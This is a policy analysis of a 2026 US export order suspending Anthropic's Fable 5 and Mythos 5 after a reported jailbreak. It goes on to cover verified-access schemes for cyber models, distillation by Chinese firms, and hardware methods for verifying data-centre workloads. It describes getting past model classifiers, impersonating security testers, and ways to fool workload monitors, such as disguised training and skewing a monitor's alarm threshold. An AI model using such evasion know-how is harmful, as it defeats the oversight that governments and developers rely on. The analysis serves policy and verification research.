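On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 "trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

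Four days later he withdrew the order altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target the weakness described in the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

### What an is-informed letter does

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The company must comply as soon as it receives the letter, and the government need not publish it or invite comments first. Nvidia received one in April 2025 requiring a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials have regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about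 particular customers, often before issuing a wider public rule. The letter to Anthropic instead covered all foreign customers. It was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The main advantage of an is-informed letter is speed, but it reduces outside scrutiny. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, do not have to approve one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

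### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The statute mentions informing a single company as one way to impose such a control, which supports Lutnick's choice of a letter. But it also sets out a process for deciding what counts as an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If he had not, he would have to show that the interim power allowed him to skip it.

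The other ground is a regulation on military intelligence. It lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This is an end-use control like those on chips, and the bureau rather than the exporter decides that there is a risk.

### Is a model "technology"?

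American export law controls goods, software and technology. It defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the drawings for a missile part. An AI model does not fit this definition easily, because there has to be an item that the model is needed for, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify one. The definition does include the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly did not refer to AI.

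The abandoned Biden-era framework avoided part of this problem by controlling model weights, which a licensing officer can treat as a file that someone sends. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) before the letter became public, but his distinction among three things the government might have meant to control still holds.

| What the government controls | When an export would happen | Whom it would affect |
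|---|---|---|
| The weights | Someone sends the file abroad or shows it to a foreign employee | Mainly foreign staff at the developer |
| Dangerous answers | The model gives a foreign user information needed for a controlled item | Users who ask for such information |
| Any use of the model | A foreign user sends a request and gets a reply | Every foreign user |

Controlling the weights has the firmest legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary customers, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would, however, have shut out some of the engineers who could repair the safeguards.

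The case for controlling answers is stronger than it may look. An engineer who explains a controlled guidance system to a foreign visitor has exported technology, and it is hard to see why the same explanation should be exempt because a model wrote it. An earlier article in Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country who gets a model to produce code for missile guidance. This theory would justify blocking particular answers or requiring good filters, but it would not obviously justify stopping a foreign customer from using Fable 5 to edit a contract. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models and did not mention individual answers.

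### Is remote access an export?

The government therefore had to rely largely on the third row, which conflicted with its own earlier advice. The Bureau of Industry and Security had issued opinions on remote computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, companies have widely relied on all three for the view that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

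The argument about foreigners inside the United States depends on the word "release" in the deemed export rule. In 2016 the bureau explained that the person has to learn something about the technology itself, so potential access alone is not enough. A Fable 5 user types a request and reads the reply without seeing the weights, the design or the source code.

Commerce's best reply is probably that users can copy part of a model through *distillation*, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude, and one of Fable 5's classifiers exists to prevent it. *Harvard Law Review* answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can often work backwards from *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code, yet the deemed export rule covers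 only source code. Sharing object code is therefore not a release, even though it can be laboriously copied in this way, and by the same reasoning chatting with a model should not be one either.

The analogy is good but covers less than half of the order, because the object code exemption applies only inside the United States. Sending object code to another country is an export. Lutnick's order also covered users abroad, and for them the better argument is that Anthropic did not send them the program in any form.

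*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic could also have used the exemption for published software, because so many people had access to Fable 5. This is hard to reconcile with the first argument, since it is difficult to maintain that Anthropic published software its customers never received. The exemption is more useful as a response to the government. If every reply to a user released the model, Anthropic had already released it to nearly anyone who wanted it before the letter arrived. Even then, the exemption would help only Fable 5, since Mythos 5 had never been open to the public.

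The House had already passed a bill to change the law, which is another reason to doubt the government's reading. The Remote Access Security Act, approved by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would add remote access to the activities the bureau can license. Crowell & Moring (2026) noted at the time that the bureau did not consider cloud services to be exports. Members would have had less reason to vote for the bill if the bureau already had this power, but the vote is only suggestive, because legislators also pass bills to settle doubts.

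Sanctions law would have been no easier to use. The Treasury already bans the provision of some cloud services to Russia, and its powers cover more kinds of transactions than export law does. But *Harvard Law Review* notes that the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and that the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### A rule for some countries applied to everyone

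The military-intelligence rule names specific countries, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement imposed for that reason unprecedented.

A government lawyer could answer that the rule is meant to prevent diversion. Chips bound for China have passed through Singapore and Malaysia, and model access is easier to divert than servers, since a Chinese officer needs only an account that appears to belong to someone in Toronto. Lutnick's letters of 26 and 30 June both mention diversion risks, so this was probably the department's reasoning.

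But followed to its conclusion, this reasoning would remove the country list from the rule, because any foreigner might pass on an answer, and so might an American. The order left out American users because export law does not treat a transfer to an American at home as an export. That made it a poor fit for a risk that came from anyone who could get past the safeguards, including US citizens.

### What each side said

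The government never published a full explanation, so its reasoning has to be pieced together from officials' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the most detailed one, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness, which he described as "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He accused it of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats a similar account from an unnamed official, who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get the release paused.

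Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on "a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department has not published those tests, and Anthropic's account does not make clear whether CAISI had finished any of them before 12 June. Kessler's explanation is hard to accept if CAISI had already judged the old safeguards strong by then. If CAISI reached that judgment later, the government may have acted on the little it knew and then changed its mind.

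In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company called the affair a misunderstanding and made several objections:

- The weakness was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that people already knew about.
- Other public models could find the same flaws without anyone having to get past a safeguard.
- No developer can prevent every such weakness, so the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.
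- The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process in law that is transparent and rests on technical facts.

Anthropic added evidence for the second objection at the end of the month. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

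That is strong evidence that this finding gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker might have found with the same method. Testers who get a small result from a strong model cannot tell at once whether the weakness goes no further or they have not tried hard enough. The government, which heard of the problem three days after the launch, had some reason to want a pause, but much less reason to keep the order for 18 days, because comparing the model with others would have taken far less time.

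Observers also suspected that a grudge lay behind the order. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as vindication. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided appeal court later sided with the Pentagon. This history does not prove why Lutnick sent the letter, but it helps explain why the House members asked whether his department had judged all models by the same standard.

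### The safeguarded product or the model beneath it

Both sides agreed that the underlying model was dangerous. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for that reason, and it advertised Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at hacking. They disagreed about whether the government should judge Fable 5 as customers received it or as it would be without its safeguards.

Under missile controls, regulators judge a rocket by its best configuration, whatever payload its maker advertises, because the buyer can change the payload. If regulators judged Fable 5 the same way, they would ignore its classifiers and put it in the same category as Mythos 5. The order of 12 June did treat the two models alike.

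But unlike someone who buys a rocket, a Fable 5 customer never takes possession of the technology. The classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, where a customer can try to fool them but cannot remove them, and Anthropic can repair them overnight. The customer is more like a country that pays someone else to launch its satellite. Missile controls mostly don't restrict such a country, because it gets a satellite into orbit without learning to build a launcher. The country could lie about what is inside the satellite, much as a user can disguise a request, so the launch company has to check.

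The comparison suggests different tests for weights and remote access. For weights, the right measure is the model's most capable configuration, because anyone who steals or downloads them can run the model without its classifiers. For remote access, the safeguarded product is a fair measure as long as the safeguards hold. A regulator who chose to test the product would have to test it again whenever the developer changed a classifier, whereas a rocket's engine stays the same after the sale.

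The government moved between these tests in its own decisions. On 26 June it let selected organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public version stayed off. This makes sense as a recipient test, because the government knew who the Mythos users were, but it looks backwards if one judges only capability. On 30 June Lutnick cited "the diversion risks now presented" by the models to explain his decision to lift the restrictions, in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The underlying model had not changed since 12 June, but Anthropic had added a classifier and made promises, so by then the department was judging the product and the company that ran it.

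The order makes less sense for Mythos 5. Its customers could already use it without the hacking safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The government may have distrusted some of the foreign organisations in Project Glasswing, but the officials quoted above spoke about Fable 5.

Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed a scale for this kind of dispute. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon finding would score low on the first. The abandoned Biden-era control made a similar comparison with what was already available, exempting closed models weaker than the best published one.

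Any such scale can grade only the jailbreaks people have found. It also gives developers a large say in grading failures of their own products, so a government would want its own testers to check the scores. A scale is still better than none, since in June Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the problem was.

### Costs of the shutdown

More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order in an open letter dated 14 June, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. They did so because organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems had lost it along with everyone else. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the outside bodies best able to judge whether the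 safeguards worked, lost access while it was still evaluating the models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the order taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day and promoted it as free of borders. The timing shows that rivals saw a marketing opportunity, but Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, and 18 days is too short a time to tell whether many customers left.

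They also argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at American laboratories, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many of these engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign. The ban would still lock out some people whom a laboratory cannot easily replace.

### Aftermath to December 2026

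#### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose, sued the government in Washington. Legion makes software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions.

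*Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have settled whether access is an export. No ruling on this is publicly known, and two obstacles make one unlikely. Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its judicial review provisions, so Legion would have to show that Lutnick had no power at all to issue the order or had violated the Constitution. Lutnick also withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, though Legion could reply that the dispute is still live because he kept the right to reinstate it.

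#### The promises behind the withdrawal

The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane lists three commitments from the letter of 30 June: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter gives no criteria for reimposing it and no right of appeal. Customers like Legion have no part in the arrangement, though much of the harm would fall on them if it breaks down.

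As part of its offer, Anthropic has said it will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also share new safeguards so the government can test them independently, and set aside computing power for joint research.

#### A second staged release

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models, the GPT-5.6 generation, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It described the step as short-term. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration "extended the restrictions" to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI described a request, not a licence requirement. The difference may be small in practice, since a competitor had just lost its best products for two weeks.

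In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, given that the President's executive order of 2 June asks developers only to share models voluntarily before release. Kessler replied that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of any developer that ignores the voluntary scheme, and that companies are now aware of this. Spencer Fane notes that the executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and concludes that the threat of another letter makes the voluntary scheme coercive. That seems right about the incentives, although a developer with sound safeguards may also prefer a month of government testing to a sudden shutdown.

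#### The Remote Access Security Act

The House bill would give the bureau a clearer basis for another such order. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). On 25 June, nearly two weeks after the Anthropic letter, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips. But *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the bill's definition of cloud services includes services that let a customer operate an AI model, so the bill could extend to models like Fable 5, depending on its final wording.

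In November the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chip rentals without waiting for the bill. Its new rule applies the licensing requirement to the shipment of chips to a data centre, so the bureau does not have to claim that renting out computing power is itself an export. This approach does not work for Fable 5, because a developer that serves customers from its own computers in the United States ships them nothing that the bureau could license.

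#### Later launches and the missing procedure

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite its "Critical" rating, it argued, as Anthropic had for Fable 5 in June, that the safeguards were strong enough.

The executive order gave officials until the beginning of August to develop a classified process for deciding which models need special attention. A secret benchmark may help the government judge a model before its release, and there are good reasons not to publish questions about hacking, but developers cannot use it to learn in advance what result would lead to a letter. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could instead publish the technical limits that concern it, using a temporary category that the control list already has for new technologies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks proportionate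 remedies. If the order had covered only the tasks that the safeguards had failed to block, Legion's lawyers would have kept their software.

The written law has since become less restrictive. In November the bureau removed its entry for model weights, the only item on the American control list written for frontier models. The bureau would need a new rule or another letter to restrict the next such model.

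## Checking the purposes that users and data centres declare

After Lutnick withdrew the June order, Anthropic went back to deciding for itself who could use its models. An AI company has to rely largely on what customers say about their plans, and someone outside a data centre knows even less about what its chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking similar declarations.

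### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian plants to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It calls this work *safeguards*, a word that has a different meaning for AI models.

The state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and each plant's operator keeps accounts of it. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 290 kg, so it should have 410 kg. If the operator finds only 404 kg, the missing 6 kg could be a measurement error, plutonium stuck in the pipes, or theft. Inspectors check the accounts, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone moved material between visits.

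The IAEA plans these checks around a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded" (definition quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies).

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
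| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so a bomb could contain less material than they state. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, and some critics want the agency to lower its figures.

The amount of missing material that inspectors need to detect determines how many items they must check. If a store held 100 sealed cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, a state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty four. An inspector who measured 44 cans at random would have a 91% chance of finding at least one of them. If even one emptied can mattered, the inspector would have to measure 90 cans for a 90% chance of finding it.

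The agency also sets a time limit for detecting diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, quotes the assumptions behind this timing, which are that the state has already built the secret workshops it needs, tested its methods, and assembled the bomb's other components.

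Safeguards have known limits. A large plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity, so accounting alone could miss a diversion. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA responded with a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

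Many plants also remain outside the system, as CIRUS did. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency concluded that safeguarded material and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful use in 2024. The conclusion does not cover what those countries keep outside safeguards, including their weapons programmes.

### Why AI has no significant quantity

Plutonium accounting works because any plutonium diverted to a secret workshop is gone from the declared store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors can count chips, but a chip looks the same whether or not it has been used for forbidden work.

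| | Plutonium | Model weights | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does diversion leave a gap? | Yes | No, because the original remains | No, because the chip remains |
| How could an inspector measure it? | By weight and radiation | By examining the file or testing the model | By monitoring the chip as it runs, or from trusted records |
| What amount should raise an alarm? | 8 kg | No agreed amount | A count of training operations, which loses meaning as training becomes more efficient |
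| How long does military conversion take? | Weeks or more | Minutes for some tasks, months for others | Weeks or months for a large training run |

There is also less time to respond. If inspectors discover missing plutonium within a month, other governments may still be able to act before the state has a bomb. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden training run after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitors to check runs while they are under way.

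Because nobody can account for copies of a model, developers and researchers have concentrated on checking the people who use models and the work that chips are doing.

### Verified access for security work

An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An engineer may use one to test a repair, and a criminal may use the same code to break in. In February 2026 OpenAI began to treat these users differently, under a scheme it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Users who provide further evidence that they defend networks can apply for less restricted models.

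In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents these figures as targets and does not report how many applicants OpenAI had rejected or how many users it had later removed. OpenAI did report that a related tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws. Without figures for misuse, outsiders cannot weigh the benefits of easier access against the harm.

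OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) demonstrates the access levels. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in web software. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and explained how to fix the flaw, but refused to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, prepared the attack and broke into a test server. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less often, so the access levels differed more in who the customers were than in what the underlying model could do.

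Approved users still face some checks:

- Filters block activities such as stealing passwords, hiding inside a network and attacking other people's systems.
- Since 1 June, individuals with the most permissive models have had to use a login that resists *phishing*, the use of fake messages or websites to steal passwords. A thief who took over an approved account would otherwise inherit its owner's access.
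- OpenAI may restrict customers whose data it does not keep, or who reach the model through another company's platform, because it sees less of what they do.
- Under OpenAI's contract for approved customers, a customer who breaks the terms must cover claims that other people bring against OpenAI as a result. Governments that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt.

In June OpenAI began letting approved security companies build the model into products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This brings the model to hospitals or small firms that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI depends on the security companies to know their customers, much as chip exporters depend on data centres to screen theirs.

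Life-science organisations can also apply for a less restricted model, under a programme that OpenAI described when it released GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI gives selected organisations access after reviewing their biosafety controls and intended use. Laboratories are easier to check than security testers in one respect, because they have premises, staff and safety procedures that an assessor can examine, while a security tester may have only a laptop.

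#### What an identity check leaves out

A security test is lawful only if the owner of the target system has agreed to it. A passport can show who the tester is but not whether the owner agreed, and an AI model usually cannot tell from the conversation either. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had posed as legitimate security testers to get Claude's help with cyberattacks. An identity check would have made this deception harder, but a state can set up a real company and hire people with genuine documents.

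OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. A developer could borrow a method from the companies that issue security certificates for websites, which ask an applicant to place a code on the site to show that they control it. A tester could do the same on a target server before the model attacks it. This would stop many false claims, but an intruder who already controlled the server could still pass the check, and it would be awkward for researchers who study software that other people run.

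Monitoring users after approval is also difficult, because honest testers routinely do things that look like attacks. Suppose OpenAI had approved 5,000 people, five of whom meant harm, and its monitors flagged four of the five along with 2% of the honest users. Staff would have to investigate about 104 accounts to find the four, and an honest tester who lost access during an emergency could suffer real harm.

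Strict limits also hinder defenders. In August, many still faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports can find unknown flaws and combine exploits into a longer attack. Each such release makes it more important to approve the right users, because an impostor who gets through gains more.

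### Distillation through ordinary accounts

Some customers want to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which one of Fable 5's safeguards is meant to prevent. Each question they ask may be harmless, so a filter that examines requests one at a time is unlikely to stop them.

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. According to their joint advisory, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They allegedly went through cloud providers and resellers that hid who was making the requests, used proxies to get around bans on users in China, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

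Spreading requests across many accounts makes them look ordinary. If a company sent 10 million requests over 20 months through 10,000 accounts, each account would send only 50 a month. Developers have to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or sets of questions that systematically cover a subject. A reseller that removes information about its users removes much of this evidence.

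The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. It appears not to have replaced their main training runs, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Copied answers could still matter greatly in later training, when a developer needs good examples of reasoning. Reuters reported in November that two people familiar with Chinese developers considered distillation one factor among several in the developers' progress.

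Distillation is also a common and lawful technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and the advisory acknowledges that it has legitimate uses. The complaint is that the six companies broke the terms under which American developers sold them access. A developer can close their accounts but cannot remove what another model has already learned.

### Military use of downloaded models

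Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without an account, so its developer cannot cut off a user by closing one. Chinese military researchers were therefore able to build ChatBIT on Meta's Llama even though the licence forbade it. Six people from three institutions wrote the ChatBIT paper, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a reprint of a Reuters report.

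The conversion probably needed little computing power. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that the team fine-tuned a model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military conversations. If each record averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 3.9 × 10^18 operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. A single H100 running at 40% of full speed could do that in under three hours, so an inspector looking for large training runs would not have noticed it.

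On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work. It later extended the permission to several American allies. The earlier ban had mostly restrained organisations that Meta could sue or embarrass, such as American defence contractors, while the Chinese researchers had ignored it. The new permission removed the disadvantage to those organisations but did not make it easier for Meta to tell who was using the model.

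Meta dismissed the case as "irrelevant" because China was already investing more than $1 trillion in technology, according to Fortune (2024). But Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the case in support of the ENFORCE Act. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* warned that the act could in effect prohibit American companies from releasing open weights. Congress did not pass the bill that session.

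A ban would achieve less now because a Chinese military researcher no longer needs an American open-weight model. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, according to Stanford HAI, but Chinese companies have since become the leading publishers of open-weight models.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that governments should focus on training data instead of weights or computing power. They worry most about intelligence and targeting, where the personal data a commercial model was trained on could help an army identify people. They would remove personal data from commercial models and consider keeping military systems entirely separate from them. Removing the data could reduce what an army gets from a model without doing further work on it. It would not have stopped the ChatBIT team, who supplied the military records themselves, and it would be hard to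 do with text scraped from the internet, which is full of personal details.

### Telling training from other work in a data centre

An inspector could check a data centre by reading the operator's code, but this would expose commercial and military secrets, so researchers have looked for less intrusive methods. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between counting how much computing a chip does, classifying what kind of work it is, and proving more detailed claims about that work without revealing the code.

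Workloads can be classified as training or *inference* (running a finished model) because the two load a chip differently. Both make predictions, but training also runs a backward pass and updates the model's parameters, so it takes about three times as much energy for the same text. The update also causes a short dip in power because the chip is waiting for its memory.

Four studies tried to detect these differences. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around one chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a clamped probe, but compared the chip's current with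 recordings of the work its operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for an entire data centre.

| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip, 17 AI models | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
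| Kimpson | One H200 chip, one small model | Caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation of a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods flagged, but 87% of runs caught within a day |

#### Scientific computing

Two of the studies also tested ordinary computing. Rahman and Tajdari's 185 runs without AI included 65 of scientific work, such as simulating many bodies moving under gravity, and their classifier learned to separate all such work from training. Gargiulo and Kulp used 25 workloads without AI and sorted their recordings into training, inference and everything else. Recordings from single chips can therefore distinguish AI work from ordinary computing, at least when nobody is trying to hide anything.

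From outside the building, it is harder to tell a large training run from other computing. In such a run, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, and the simulated meter is designed to detect that rhythm. A scientific program that alternates in the same way could set it off, as could a group of servers processing large batches of documents with a finished model.

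#### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble detecting a disguise in which the operator trained only a small set of added parameters (*low-rank adaptation*) and hid short bursts of this training among long stretches of inference. Detection recovered when they added a rule based on the power dip during an update. The disguises they tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so an operator would have to pay for extra chips to stay hidden.

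Rahman and Tajdari gave the cheat a copy of their classifier. In one version, the cheat trained only while the copy estimated the chance of training at below 30%, and otherwise switched to other work. Such tactics evaded an earlier classifier up to 94% of the time. After the researchers trained the classifier on examples of the same trick, it caught every case. An inspector could train a classifier this way only after discovering the trick.

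In the simulated data centre, the only disguise that worked well was to vary the amount of work in each training step so much that the rhythm disappeared. In small experiments, this took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A battery between the chips and the meter might be cheaper, since it could smooth out the rhythm without slowing the training, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test one.

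#### Comparing the work with the declaration

Kimpson's method is the closest to nuclear safeguards. The operator declares its work, the inspector records the chip's current during that work, and later readings that look different raise an alarm. The inspector needs no examples of cheating. An alarm does not prove a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear accounts, which prompts inspectors to investigate.

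The monitor's weak point is the set of sample recordings used to set its alarm level. Kimpson set the level so that about 5% of the recordings of permitted work would exceed it. When he added 18 five-second recordings of training to the 340 of permitted work, training made up slightly over 5% of the total. The alarm level rose, and the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. A dishonest operator could therefore hide that kind of training by running ninety seconds of training while the samples were being recorded. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspector would have seen nothing wrong. Running a known training job as a test would not have exposed the problem either, because the monitor still caught undisguised training.

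If the inspector leaves something out of the recording, the failure is at least obvious. When Kimpson omitted idle time, the monitor raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An operator with hundreds of customers would have far more kinds of work to record than there were in this experiment, which used a single small model, and nobody has measured how well the method works in that case.

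#### False alarms

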